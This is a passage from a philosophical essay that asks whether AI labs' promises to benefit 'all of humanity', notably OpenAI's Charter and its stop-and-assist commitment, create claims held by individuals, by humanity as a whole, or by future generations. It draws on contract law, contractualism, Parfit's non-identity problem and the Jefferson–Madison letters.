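Humanity, like an infant, might become an agent one day. Wringe notes that individuals who are not yet a group agent can become one by adopting a decision procedure. But an infant can suffer, whereas humanity feels nothing beyond what people feel. The comparison therefore better supports claims held by people, separately or together, than a claim held by humanity as a single entity.

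**Uptake.** Like Thomson and Owens, Lovett and Riedener hold that a promise needs acceptance, but they add that an agent can accept for the promisee. If you promise something to my sister and I accept on her behalf, you owe it to her. Nobody has the authority to accept for humanity in this way, and it would be strange if a few readers of the Charter could acquire a claim for everyone else. Some promises do seem to bind even if the promisee never hears them. A railway company that promises a refund to everyone on a delayed train owes one to the passenger who slept through the announcement. But that passenger had bought a ticket, and most people have no comparable relationship with OpenAI. Uptake is probably the hardest premise to answer.

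**Membership.** More than a hundred million people are born each year and tens of millions die, so humanity's membership in 2026 differs from its membership in 2018. Lovett and Riedener observe that a promise you make to Oxford stays with the university when staff leave for other jobs. On the corporate conception, humanity could keep its claim in the same way. On the collective conception, each birth or death changes who holds the right. Jones thinks this matters little in practice as long as the members' interests stay reasonably constant, and people's interest in surviving the development of AGI is unlikely to change much.

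**A standpoint for complaint.** Humanity has no official who can complain to OpenAI on its behalf, but a party can have a grievance without a spokesman. If a company secretly overcharges a million customers, they have a grievance before any lawyer finds them. Here again, though, each customer has her own grievance. For humanity to have a separate one, something would have to be bad for humanity that was not simply bad for the people in it.

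### What humanity's claim would add to people's claims

Individualists deny that anything could be bad for humanity in this way. The philosopher Michael Hartney holds that only the lives of individual people have ultimate value, and that groups matter because of what they contribute to those lives. On this view, if OpenAI harmed everyone on Earth, it would have about eight billion victims, and adding humanity as another victim would count the same harm twice.

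As Jones notes, this is mainly an objection to the corporate conception, since the collective conception gives a group no standing apart from its members. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism as "a religious principle", and prefers the corporate view of peoples in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*. Even if Seymour is right, that view does not easily extend to humanity, because the peoples Rawls had in mind have governments and common sympathies.

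Lovett and Riedener argue that organisations have no welfare or moral standing and that, strictly speaking, we owe them nothing. On their account, breaking a promise to an organisation is wrong because it frustrates people's interest in taking part in successful group action. They reject the simpler view that you owe a promise to Oxford to its members as individuals, since you could not make up for breaking it by restocking their private wine collections. Their account works well for Oxford but does not extend to humanity, which does not act as a group and so has no group actions for people to take part in.

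Defenders of group rights can answer the individualist by pointing to goods that nobody can enjoy alone, which the legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls participatory goods. A party, a team game or a common language is good for each person only because others share in it. Réaume argues that if anyone has a right to such a good, it must be a group.

The survival of the species may be a good of this kind. Suppose an AI system painlessly made everyone infertile, and everyone now alive went on to live a long life. Human history would end with the last of them. People who wanted children could complain, but their complaints do not seem to cover everything that would be wrong.

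An individualist can explain a good deal of the rest. Teachers, scientists and builders do much of their work for people who will come after them, and that work would lose much of its point if nobody came after them. Hartney argues that the interests people have as members of a group are still their own. Anyone who finds this explanation incomplete could say that humanity has an interest in its own survival beyond the interests of its members. Preda thinks many arguments for group rights rely on an assumption of this kind, and that this assumption requires the corporate conception.

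The philosopher Miodrag Jovanović holds that groups can have value independently of what they contribute to their members' well-being. But something can be valuable without having claims. Someone who destroyed the Grand Canyon would act wrongly, but would not wrong the canyon. Human extinction could likewise be a terrible loss without wronging humanity as a single entity.

A claim that people hold jointly is easier to defend, and it could add something to their separate claims. Jones imagines that only one person has a right that her nation govern itself. Her compatriots would then be self-governing only because she was entitled to it, which would give her an unacceptable authority over their lives. Omar would have the same kind of authority if he alone had a right that OpenAI stop racing, because everyone else's safety would depend on what OpenAI owed him. If people hold that right jointly,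 each can demand that OpenAI respect it, even if her own interest would be too small to justify the demand.

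## "All of humanity" read as each person or as one whole

"All of humanity" is ambiguous. On the distributive reading it means every person, and each person has a separate claim. On the collective reading it means the human community as a whole, and there is only one claim, whether humanity holds it as a single entity or people hold it jointly. The reading determines both what a lab must do to keep its promise and who could release it. For example, a head teacher who promises that a new timetable will benefit the school as a whole can keep her promise even if a few pupils lose their favourite lesson, but she can't if she promised that it would benefit every pupil.

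### A deployment that leaves 3 per cent worse off

Suppose a lab deploys an AI system that makes 97 per cent of the world's eight billion people better off by $1,000 a year each, and the other 3 per cent, or 240 million people, worse off by $5,000 a year each. The gains total $7.76 trillion a year and the losses $1.2 trillion, so humanity is $6.56 trillion a year richer, or $820 per person. Money is a rough measure of welfare, since $5,000 matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, but suppose that total welfare rises too. The lab has then kept its promise on the collective reading, but has broken it to 240 million people on the distributive reading.

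The numbers in the example above are invented, but economists take the pattern seriously. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises the wages of workers whose labour complements it and lowers the wages of workers it can replace. To leave nobody worse off, the government has to tax the workers who gain and subsidise those who lose. In the example, a tax of $160 on each winner would pay each loser about $5,170 and leave everyone better off. Humanity could therefore keep the distributive promise at little cost, but a lab cannot tax the winners, so keeping its promise would depend partly on governments.

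A technology that leaves nobody worse off may still not benefit everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The women they treated gained and other women were no worse off than before, but the invention did not benefit everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone "has a claim to benefit materially" from advanced technologies, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. They base this claim on human rights, fairness and the contributions that people everywhere make to knowledge, not on a promise. If they are right, a lab released from its promise would still have a duty to meet this claim.

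The collective reading can still take into account how gains and losses are distributed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that a single aggregate objective can conceal who gains and who loses, and proposes letting gains offset losses only above agreed minimum levels. Applied to the promise, this could mean that a community has not benefited if some of its members have lost their health or livelihoods, however much the rest have gained. A lab could then keep its promise if some people became slightly poorer, but not if some went hungry.

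### Benefit in prospect and benefit in outcome

The distributive reading is ambiguous when nobody knows how things will turn out. A lab might promise benefit in prospect, meaning that everyone's expected position improves, or benefit in outcome, meaning that nobody ends up worse off. If nobody could have predicted who the 240 million losers would be, each person had a 97 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 3 per cent chance of losing $5,000, an expected gain of $820. The lab would then have kept a promise of benefit in prospect but broken one of benefit in outcome. If everyone could have foreseen that the losers would be translators, the translators' prospects would have worsened, and the lab would have broken both promises.

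Philosophers have debated a similar question about contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person. Contractualists refuse to add up small benefits to different people to outweigh a large loss to one, so they would save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches. They disagree about whether to judge a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to each person in the end (ex post).

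The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out and criticises. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
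- The selective vaccine restores 999,000 children to full health but is certain to fail 1,000 children whose names we know.

Frick prefers the risky vaccine to the paralysing one, and the paralysing one to the selective one. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine, because at least one child will almost certainly die with either of the other vaccines, and that child loses more than the use of a leg.

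Frick's argument starts with a single child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the risky one has an expected value of 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would give her the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we chose what was best for them given what we knew at the time. A lab could say the same to the 240 million people who lose out, provided it had no way of knowing who they would be.

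Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but rejects it. Suppose a computer failure destroys the test results that identified the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine cannot help. The vaccine would still fail to save the same children, but as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. Frick's view therefore permits the selective vaccine, which it ruled out before the failure.

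In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose whether he shoots at the one in the thin box or at the other twenty-five. The one would die. The twenty-five have thicker glass, so they would survive but be disfigured, which scores 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and about 9.52 if he disfigures twenty-five. Frick's view then favours letting him kill the one, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change what you ought to do.

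This is a serious problem for benefit in prospect as a reading of the labs' promises, because a lab could keep its promise by staying ignorant. If a study would reveal that translators are going to lose, the lab could choose not to commission it. Frick gives a partial answer. In a case like that of the lost test results, he defends using the vaccine because identifying the doomed children would be very expensive, which suggests that a lab would have no such excuse if the study were cheap. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes instead to discount people's complaints by the objective risk they face, not by what anyone knows. The translators would then have the same complaint whether or not the lab had done the study.

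Benefit in outcome, by contrast, is almost impossible to deliver. As *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out, if people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, the risks of most public policy become hard to justify. Suppose each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending up worse off because of AI. The probability that nobody ended up worse off would be only about one in 3,000. No sensible lab would promise that outcome, which is some reason to doubt that any lab has.

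A lab could more plausibly promise everyone good prospects and compensation for anyone who turned out to be unlucky. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why we should compensate people harmed by a useful but risky practice. That seems right, because a lab that owed the losers only good prospects has already given them what it owed. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. Such a promise would be demanding, but a lab could keep it, at least with governments' help.

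| What happens in the example | Collective reading | Benefit in prospect | Benefit in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could tell who would lose | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| The losers were predictable | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| The winners reliably compensate the losers in full | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### Releasing eight billion claims

On the distributive reading, each person can release a lab only from what it owes to her. If 90 per cent of eight billion people did so, the lab would still be bound by its promise to about 800 million others. More than a quarter of the world's people are under eighteen, so even 90 per cent would be impossible unless parents could release the lab on their children's behalf.

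The effect of these releases depends on what the lab promised. If it had promised everyone $100, the releases would cut its bill from $800 billion to $80 billion. But OpenAI could not stop racing for the sake of 800 million people and keep racing for everyone else. If each person has a separate claim to the stop-and-assist commitment, one person's refusal to release OpenAI would keep the whole duty in place.

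If the promise is to each person, any one person could veto a release, but the veto would not rule out a justified breach. This limit weakens the objection that it is absurd for one person to have a veto over a decision that affects everybody. If the promise is to humanity as a whole, a single release would end the duty, but someone would need the authority to give it, perhaps through a vote.

A lab can't switch between the readings when convenient. If it argues that each user released it from the promise by accepting its terms of service, it assumes that users have separate claims they can give up. Anyone it harmed then has a separate claim too, so it can't excuse harm to a minority on the ground that humanity as a whole gained.

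### When one promisee can release for all

Suppose Ruth had promised Omar and his sister together that she would drive their mother to the hospital. Most people would think Omar cannot release Ruth while his sister still wants her to drive. American contract law sometimes allows such a release.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises that law in its Restatements. A committee of the Washington State Bar Association reprinted the original rules in *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Contracts* (1934). Under those rules, whether several promisees have separate rights or one joint right depends on the intention the promisor expressed in the contract. If the promisor expressed none, their rights are separate where their interests in performance are distinct, and joint where they share an interest. Any joint promisee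 can release the promisor, which ends the right of them all. Sections 297 to 300 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1981, keep the core of these rules but allow an agreement to limit each promisee's power.

This rule makes sense for business partners because they chose one another, share what the debtor pays, and can sue a partner who cheats them. The rule also spares the debtor from investigating how they have divided their interests. But if humanity were a joint promisee in this sense, Omar could release OpenAI on behalf of eight billion people by sending it an email, and so could OpenAI's chief executive, since he is also part of humanity.

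Under the original rules, however, a promisee can ask a court to forbid a release that would defraud her. If the release has already happened, she keeps her interest if the promisor gave nothing in return or had reason to know of the fraud. The Restatement (Second) extends similar protection to any release that violates one promisee's duty to another. These rules would probably defeat a release by the chief executive. It is less clear that they would defeat a release by an honest stranger who believed that the stop-and-assist commitment had become dangerous, because he would be defrauding nobody, and it is hard to say what duty he owes to eight billion people about a promise that OpenAI made.

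Other rules give one promisee less power. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes model rules for international commercial contracts. Under its *Chapter 11*, if each of several creditors can claim the whole debt, a release by one normally removes only that creditor's share. If three companies lend €300,000 and one accepts €60,000 to settle its €100,000 share, the others can still claim €200,000. Trans-Lex's *Plurality of creditors* (2016), part of a collection of commercial law principles from the University of Cologne, is stricter, and a release by one joint creditor has no effect on the others. The stricter rule fits the stop-and-assist commitment better, because nobody can subtract one person's share from a duty to stop racing.

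UNIDROIT also recognises claims that creditors can make only by acting together, such as two companies' claim to occupy an office they have rented jointly. If a release worked in the same way, humanity could release OpenAI only if everyone agreed, so each person would have a veto under the collective reading too. Large groups of creditors usually avoid this problem by agreeing on arrangements in advance. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a trustee enforces a company's bonds on behalf of all the bondholders, and must do so if a set percentage of them demands it. Bondholders accept those terms when they buy the bonds, but humanity has accepted no terms from OpenAI.

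### Which reading the labs' words support

OpenAI has used both kinds of language in its statements, many of which campaigners quote in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). In its 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole", which sounds collective. In 2019 it said it wanted to ensure that most of the value it created "benefits everyone", which sounds distributive. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity", which seems to treat humanity as a single beneficiary.

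The shift from "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity" in the tax filings that Willison collected is weak evidence that OpenAI moved from a collective promise to a distributive one. OpenAI had already used "all of humanity" in its Charter in 2018, when the filings still had "humanity as a whole", so it probably treated the phrases as interchangeable.

The Charter leans towards the distributive reading. In it, OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", and "all" is hard to read as anything but everyone. The company has kept up this language. Amir (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman lays out his company's vision*, quotes its hope of building technology "to benefit everyone". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, describes its medical programme more cautiously, hoping it will speed up research so that "everyone can benefit" from new treatments.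 A cure that most people could not afford might meet that description, read generously, but it would not meet Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard.

Anthropic's phrase "the long term benefit of humanity" fits the collective reading better. It contains no "all" or "everyone", and a company that aims at the long term can accept losses to some people now for larger gains later. Google DeepMind's aim "to benefit humanity" also gives little sign that each person has a separate claim.

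A single reading may not suit everything a lab has promised. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that we must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". One person can have agency while another lacks it, but people can control humanity's future only together. The original Restatement's default rule would divide the Charter's promises in a similar way. People's claims to the benefits of AGI would be separate, because they have distinct interests in their own incomes and medical care. Their claim to the stop-and-assist commitment would be joint, because they share an interest in avoiding a reckless race.

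This mixed reading seems the most reasonable for OpenAI, as long as it leaves out the rule that one joint promisee can release the promisor for all. A person who gave up her share of the benefits would then release OpenAI from its promise of that share, but not from its commitment to stop racing.

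## People who do not yet exist as promisees

More than a billion people alive today were born after OpenAI published its Charter. If the Charter's promise to "all of humanity" covers them, OpenAI made a promise to people who did not yet exist, and it may equally cover people who will not exist for centuries. Anthropic also seems to have later generations in mind when it commits to serving the "long term benefit of humanity".

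A strict will theorist excludes people who do not yet exist, because they cannot release anyone from a promise. An interest theorist who includes infants might want to include future people too, but some philosophers think that nobody can hold a claim before they exist.

### The non-existence objection

Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, sets out the objection in three steps:

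1. Future people do not exist.
2. Someone who does not exist cannot hold rights.
3. So future people cannot hold rights.

Griffith quotes several versions of the objection that people who do not yet exist cannot have rights. Richard De George thinks this follows from the present tense of the verb "to have". Macklin holds that rights belong to actual people, and that future people are, at present, only possible ones. Beckerman and Pasek apply the objection to a bomb set to explode in two hundred years. The bomb will harm many people, but in their view the bomber does not violate the victims' rights, because the victims had none when he planted it.

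Someone could accept this and still condemn the bomber by saying that he had a duty not to plant the bomb but did not owe that duty to the victims. Earl (2011) goes further in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, arguing that we have no moral obligations to future generations at all. But a woman who loses her legs to the bomb in 2226 seems to have as good a complaint against the bomber as if he had posted it to her from another country. If the argument implies that he did not wrong her, one of its premises is probably false.

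Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, starts from the law, which can protect property for a child in the womb, though the child's right lapses if she dies before birth. Feinberg thinks future generations have rights that are likewise contingent on their being born. We do not know who will live here in five hundred years, but we know that they will need fertile soil and fresh air. He compares them to shadowy figures in the distance, and argues that our not knowing who or how many they are would not justify throwing bombs at them.

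Elliot (1989), in *The Rights of Future People*, builds two replies on Feinberg's suggestion. The first is that people can have rights before they exist. The second is that, even if they cannot, the rights they will have later constrain what we may do now. The second is harder to resist because Elliot can make it while granting De George's point about the present tense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* argues similarly that future people will have rights based on the interests they have then, and that we can already damage those interests. Gosseries (2008), in *On Future Generations' Future Rights*, mentions a practical use of this idea in proposals to reserve seats in parliament for defending future generations.

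Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, asks what makes a duty to future people binding before they exist. Hohfeld held that a duty and a claim are two sides of one relation. But if a duty binds OpenAI in 2026 and the matching claim begins in 2090, the relation has only one side for sixty-four years. Campos gives the example of rules for canned baby food that keeps so long that the babies who will eat it do not exist yet. We expect such babies to exist, which is a good reason for the rules, but in Campos's view it does not follow that their future rights make the rules binding today.

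Griffith replies that a duty and a claim can exist at different times. He relies on eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real. On this view, a person in 2090 is rather like a person in another country, who is not here but has her rights where she is. Not everyone accepts eternalism, but the reply may need only the weaker assumption that someone will exist whose interests OpenAI disregarded.

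Another objection is that people in 2090 could not make OpenAI stop racing in 2027, so they could not have a right to have it stop. Beckerman and Pasek give the analogy of a boy who cannot have a right to a toy that another child has already destroyed. Griffith answers that the relevant question is whether the party with the duty can fulfil it when it has the duty, as OpenAI could in 2027.

These replies work well enough for duties not to harm, but they do not settle how much weight future people's claims should have. De-Shalit (1992), in *Community and the Rights of Future Generations*, accepts Elliot's conclusion but thinks the main question is how to balance future people's claims against those of people alive now. For example, a lab that slows down to protect later generations may also delay a medicine that somebody needs this year.

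### A promise to a child not yet conceived

A promise is harder to extend to future people than a duty not to harm them. The duty not to plant a bomb that could injure them later, for example, rests on interests they will have, whoever they turn out to be. But a promise is usually made between two parties, and in this case one of them does not exist yet.

Suppose Ruth has no children yet. She writes a letter to her first child, promising to keep her grandmother's violin for them, and puts the letter in a drawer. A year later she sells the violin to pay for a new roof. Five years after that she has a daughter, Leah, who finds the letter at fifteen.

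Leah may be disappointed, but Ruth probably did not break a promise to her. Ruth seems to have changed a plan while it still concerned only herself. If she had sold the violin after Leah read the letter, Leah would have a much stronger complaint. By contrast, suppose Ruth had painted the spare room with lead paint in the year she sold the violin, knowing a child would sleep there. Leah's poisoning would be just as serious a wrong as if Ruth had painted the room after Leah was born.

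The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main types of theories of promising, which differ in how easily they can count Ruth's letter as a promise to Leah. Joint commitment theories have the most difficulty, since Leah could not commit herself to anything with Ruth. Expectation theories have almost as much, because Leah expected nothing when Ruth sold the violin. A conventionalist could say that a practice of promising things to future children would be useful. Normative power theories seem to accommodate the letter most easily, because they hold that promisors bind themselves directly, by their own powers. But Owens and Shiffrin, who hold views of this kind, also want the promisee to receive something, such as authority over what the promisor does.

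The main obstacle is probably that Ruth could change her mind before anyone had received the promise, not that she failed to communicate it. Theories of promising usually assume that a promisor must intend to communicate the promise to the listener, an assumption that *Knotty Promises, or How to Lose Friends and Alienate People* disputes. Ruth did intend to communicate with her child, and the letter eventually arrived. OpenAI's Charter could reach readers in 2090 in the same way.

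*Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises* (Albrecht 2018) argues that we can make promises to people who cannot acknowledge them if we are responsible for those people's moral and personal development. On that view, Ruth might be able to make a promise to Leah, at least once Ruth had decided to become a parent. The argument does not show that OpenAI can make promises to people in 2090, because OpenAI has no such responsibility for them.

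Ruth's letter is perhaps best understood as a standing offer, which becomes a promise to Leah once Leah exists, if Ruth has not withdrawn it by then. On this reading, the billion people younger than the Charter have a fairly good claim, because OpenAI was still publishing it after they were born. People born after OpenAI had abandoned the Charter would have no promissory claim.

A defender of Feinberg could object that a father can leave a house in his will to a child who is not yet born, and that if he dies, his executor may not sell it for her own benefit. But the father has then given up control of the house, and the executor already has duties that a court can enforce. Ruth kept the violin and the letter in her own possession. The law also limits gifts to the remote future. Feinberg quotes a legal textbook according to which nobody can now order their fortune to accumulate for a hundred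 years before their descendants receive it.

Later generations would still have some protection under the standing-offer reading, because a lab could owe them a duty not to cause a catastrophe even if it had promised nothing. They would need a promise mainly to claim a share of the benefits of AGI.

### The non-identity problem

A second difficulty, which affects duties not to harm as well as promises, comes from a fact about conception that Parfit (1984) explains in *The Non-Identity Problem*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a month later instead, that child would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and you would never have existed.

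Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited, this boy would never have existed, so her decision was not worse for him. If we think she should have waited, we need a reason other than that waiting would have been better for her child.

Large decisions change who is born across whole populations, because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive. The European Commission has estimated that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. He thinks that a century or two after a major change of policy, the community would contain nobody who would have existed without it.

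A decision to keep racing towards AGI would surely affect who is born later. Suppose that in 2030 a careful rival is close to AGI, and OpenAI breaks its promise to stop competing. Both companies hurry, and their systems help a few governments to stay in power for centuries. Mira, who is born in 2230, has far less freedom than people would have had if OpenAI had kept its promise, but her life is worth living. She complains about the broken promise, but the race also changed where people worked, whom they married and when they had children. If OpenAI had stopped, other, freer people would be alive in 2230, and Mira would not.

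OpenAI's breach was therefore not worse for Mira or anyone else alive in 2230. The problem does not arise for people who were already alive in 2030, but it affects some of the children conceived soon afterwards and a growing proportion of those conceived later.

Parfit thinks there can still be moral reasons against such choices. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would mean that 1,000 fewer children a year are born with a certain disability. In one, doctors treat women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born without the disability. In the other, doctors advise women to delay conception for two months, so different children are born without it. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. If he is right, the reason not to make life worse in 2230 is just as strong as if the same people would have lived either way. But a claim has to belong to a particular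 person, and this reason does not rest on what OpenAI did to Mira, so it does not give her one.

### Whether the breach wrongs Mira

Mira could reply that her complaint does not depend on being worse off, because OpenAI promised to stop racing and did not. But OpenAI could not have kept this promise to Mira, because she would never have existed if it had stopped.

Parfit considers the idea that it is wrong to cause someone to exist with a right that nobody can fulfil. He responds by citing a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was 14 when he was born. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and the man was outraged at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never existed. Parfit thinks that if we told the man his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could say that he waived it, and our objection would fail.

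Parfit admits that not everyone would react like this, so an appeal to rights may retain some force. But he thinks it has none if those people are much better off than we are, since no plausible theory gives them a right to be better off still. A promise may be an exception, because it can give you a right to something you would otherwise have no right to, such as a second house. People who turned out to be rich could likewise have a claim to the larger share of AGI's benefits that a lab had promised them.

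*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) discusses an example James Woodward used to defend the appeal to rights. A racist airline refuses to sell a ticket to a Black passenger, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The airline's refusal saved her life but still violated her rights. Parfit responded with the case of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. He explained that the surgeon does not violate the patient's rights because she would have consented. Woodward answered that the surgeon, unlike the airline, never violated a right in the first place.

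Hurley and Weinberg find this answer incomplete, because Woodward does not explain the difference. They argue that Parfit confuses consenting to an act with being glad of its results. A plastic surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman without her permission wrongs her, even if she likes her new face. This distinction seems right. The man who wrote to *The Times* could release his mother from whatever she owed him, but his being glad to exist would not release her, and he could not release other mothers from what they owed their own children.

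The airline could have respected the passenger's rights by selling her a ticket, whereas OpenAI had no way of keeping its promise to Mira. A closer comparison is a hotel that promises every guest a sea view but has only fifty rooms with one. It rents Leah a fifty-first room, which faces the car park. The hotel could have kept its promise to every guest only by turning Leah away. Every other hotel in town is full, so she is glad of the room, but she can fairly ask for some of her money back. A party can therefore break a promise to someone even if the only way to avoid breaking it was never to let that person become a promisee.

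Leah, however, would have existed without the hotel, so she could in principle have been better off elsewhere. Mira's case, unlike Leah's, needs an account of harm that does not compare her life with the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice describes a threshold conception, on which we can harm someone by bringing her into existence in a worse condition than we owe her. Herstein (2009) explores whether "threshold interests" could give future people rights despite the non-identity problem. It is hard to say where a general threshold should lie, but when someone has made a promise, the threshold can be what they promised.

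If Mira was a promisee, she probably has a complaint, even though she would not exist without the breach. It is less certain that she was a promisee. On the standing-offer reading, OpenAI had abandoned its promise two hundred years before she could receive it, so her complaint would have to rest on a duty that did not come from the promise.

### A breach that leaves no future promisees

Feinberg imagines that everyone alive agrees never to have children, so that our species dies out within a few decades. He thinks this would be a deeply moving tragedy but "would violate no one's rights". Future people would have had interests for us to respect only if they had come into existence.

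If OpenAI broke its promise and the race produced a system that killed everyone, OpenAI would wrong more than eight billion living people, none of whom would have agreed to it. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would also wrong the people who would otherwise have lived after them.

1. Only someone who exists at some time can hold a claim.
2. If the breach causes extinction, the people who would have lived later never exist.
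3. So they never hold a claim, and the breach does not wrong them.

Griffith's eternalism and Elliot's appeal to the rights that people will have cannot help if there will be no future people, because both need future people to hold the claims or rights. The uncomfortable result is that a reckless lab might wrong billions of people by leaving later generations poor and unfree, but would wrong no one in those generations by preventing them from existing.

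One objection to this result is that a promisor cannot escape a promise by preventing its condition from being met. If Ruth promises Omar's brother £50 if he reaches her door by noon, and then locks the garden gate, she can't reasonably refuse to pay on the ground that he never reached the door. Similarly, perhaps a lab that owes people something if they come to exist cannot excuse itself by making sure that they don't. But the cases differ, because Omar's brother already exists when Ruth locks him out, while the people the lab prevents from existing never do.

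To treat the never-born like the brother, we would have to give claims to merely possible people. Campos points out that, from the present, all possible future people have the same status, including the great majority who will never exist. If each had a claim to exist, every couple who decided against having a child would disregard somebody's claim. Hardly anybody believes that, which is a good reason to accept the first premise.

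The dead have a better case for being promisees than people who are never born. Several hundred million people who were alive when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 have since died. Feinberg argues that a promise survives the promisee's death, since otherwise nobody would bother with wills or life insurance. His preferred explanation is that some of the dead person's interests survive as claims that others can represent, though he allows that the promisor might instead have a duty with no corresponding right. If the people who have died since 2018 were promisees, and cared what happened to their grandchildren, a breach that ended humanity could wrong them as well as the living.

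The claims of the living would be enough to make such a breach a grave wrong. A decision that raised the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point would kill more than 80 million people on average. But these claims do not account for the lives people would have lived afterwards. Parfit (2017) discusses the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Principles of this kind imply that it would not be worse if there were no people. Someone who rejects that implication needs a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on extinction being worse for someone.

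In earlier work, Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live whatever we do, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would otherwise have lived. That explains what is wrong with bringing about Mira's world, but not what is wrong with extinction, which changes the number of people. He wanted a wider principle to cover such cases, which he called Theory X, but had not yet found it. Otsuka thinks it matters whether a particular person is worse off than she could have been, but that the goodness of an outcome also matters, regardless of who is in it.

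On either approach, a lab's duty to preserve the human future beyond those now alive is about future people and exists partly because of them, but the lab does not owe it to them. The lab would have this duty even if it had never made a promise. Other moral considerations might outweigh the duty, but nobody could release the lab from it, because nobody holds a claim to it.

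## Whether the living can waive what is owed to the unborn

Suppose that people not yet born have claims on a lab, or will have them once they exist. Even if everyone alive today released the lab from its promise, those later people would not have agreed to the release. Whether the living could waive those claims on their behalf depends on what powers one generation has over the next, a question Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated by letter in the first year of the French Revolution.

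### Jefferson and Madison

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789) argues that no generation can bind another. Jefferson began from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces without using up the property itself, so a farmer with a usufruct in a field may sell the wheat but not the topsoil. Jefferson reasoned that if a man could charge his debts to his land for ever, he could spend in one lifetime what the land would yield over several, and the land would then belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a nation.

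He worked out how long a nation's debts could last. If everyone in a generation turned 21 on the same day and died 34 years later, they could borrow for 34 years at the age of 21, but for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked for the time it takes for half of the adults alive when a debt begins to die. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with that many births a year, and the same ages at death, would always have 348,417 members over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years. Beyond that term, he concluded, not even the whole nation assembled could extend a debt, and every law and constitution would expire too. (With modern life expectancy, the term would be well over thirty years.)

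In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that the living inherit both the earth and what the dead built on it, and can fairly be charged for those improvements. If a nation borrows to repel an invasion, it spares later generations a conquest, so they can reasonably help repay the loan, as long as their share does not exceed the benefit they received. Madison also thought that people tacitly assent to the laws they grow up under if they do not object to them. Without tacit assent, he argued, each newcomer to a society would have to approve its laws expressly before a majority could bind them. He still admired Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation".

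Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living does not show that they may waive what a lab owes the unborn. He denied only that one generation can impose duties on the next, whereas a waiver would take away claims that the next generation has. Even if Ruth cannot leave her daughter Leah a debt, that does not mean she can cancel a debt that somebody else owes Leah. Jefferson's idea of a usufruct also counts against a waiver. *Generational Debt*, from the museum at Jefferson's home, Monticello, reads him as allowing the living only what they can fairly use in their own lifetimes. Some courts apply a related idea to rivers and shorelines, which they say governments hold in trust.

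Madison's reply gives more support to a defender of waivers, because it allows the living to pass on a burden if they also pass on a larger benefit. His idea of tacit assent helps less. People born in 2090 might come to accept a decision made in 2030, and their acceptance might then release the lab, but they cannot give it in advance and they might refuse.

### How trust law treats unborn beneficiaries

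Trust lawyers regularly face a small version of this problem. Under the rule in the English case *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and divide the property, whatever its founder wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to the whole property, and all agree. A trust whose beneficiaries include future grandchildren cannot end this way, because the grandchildren cannot agree.

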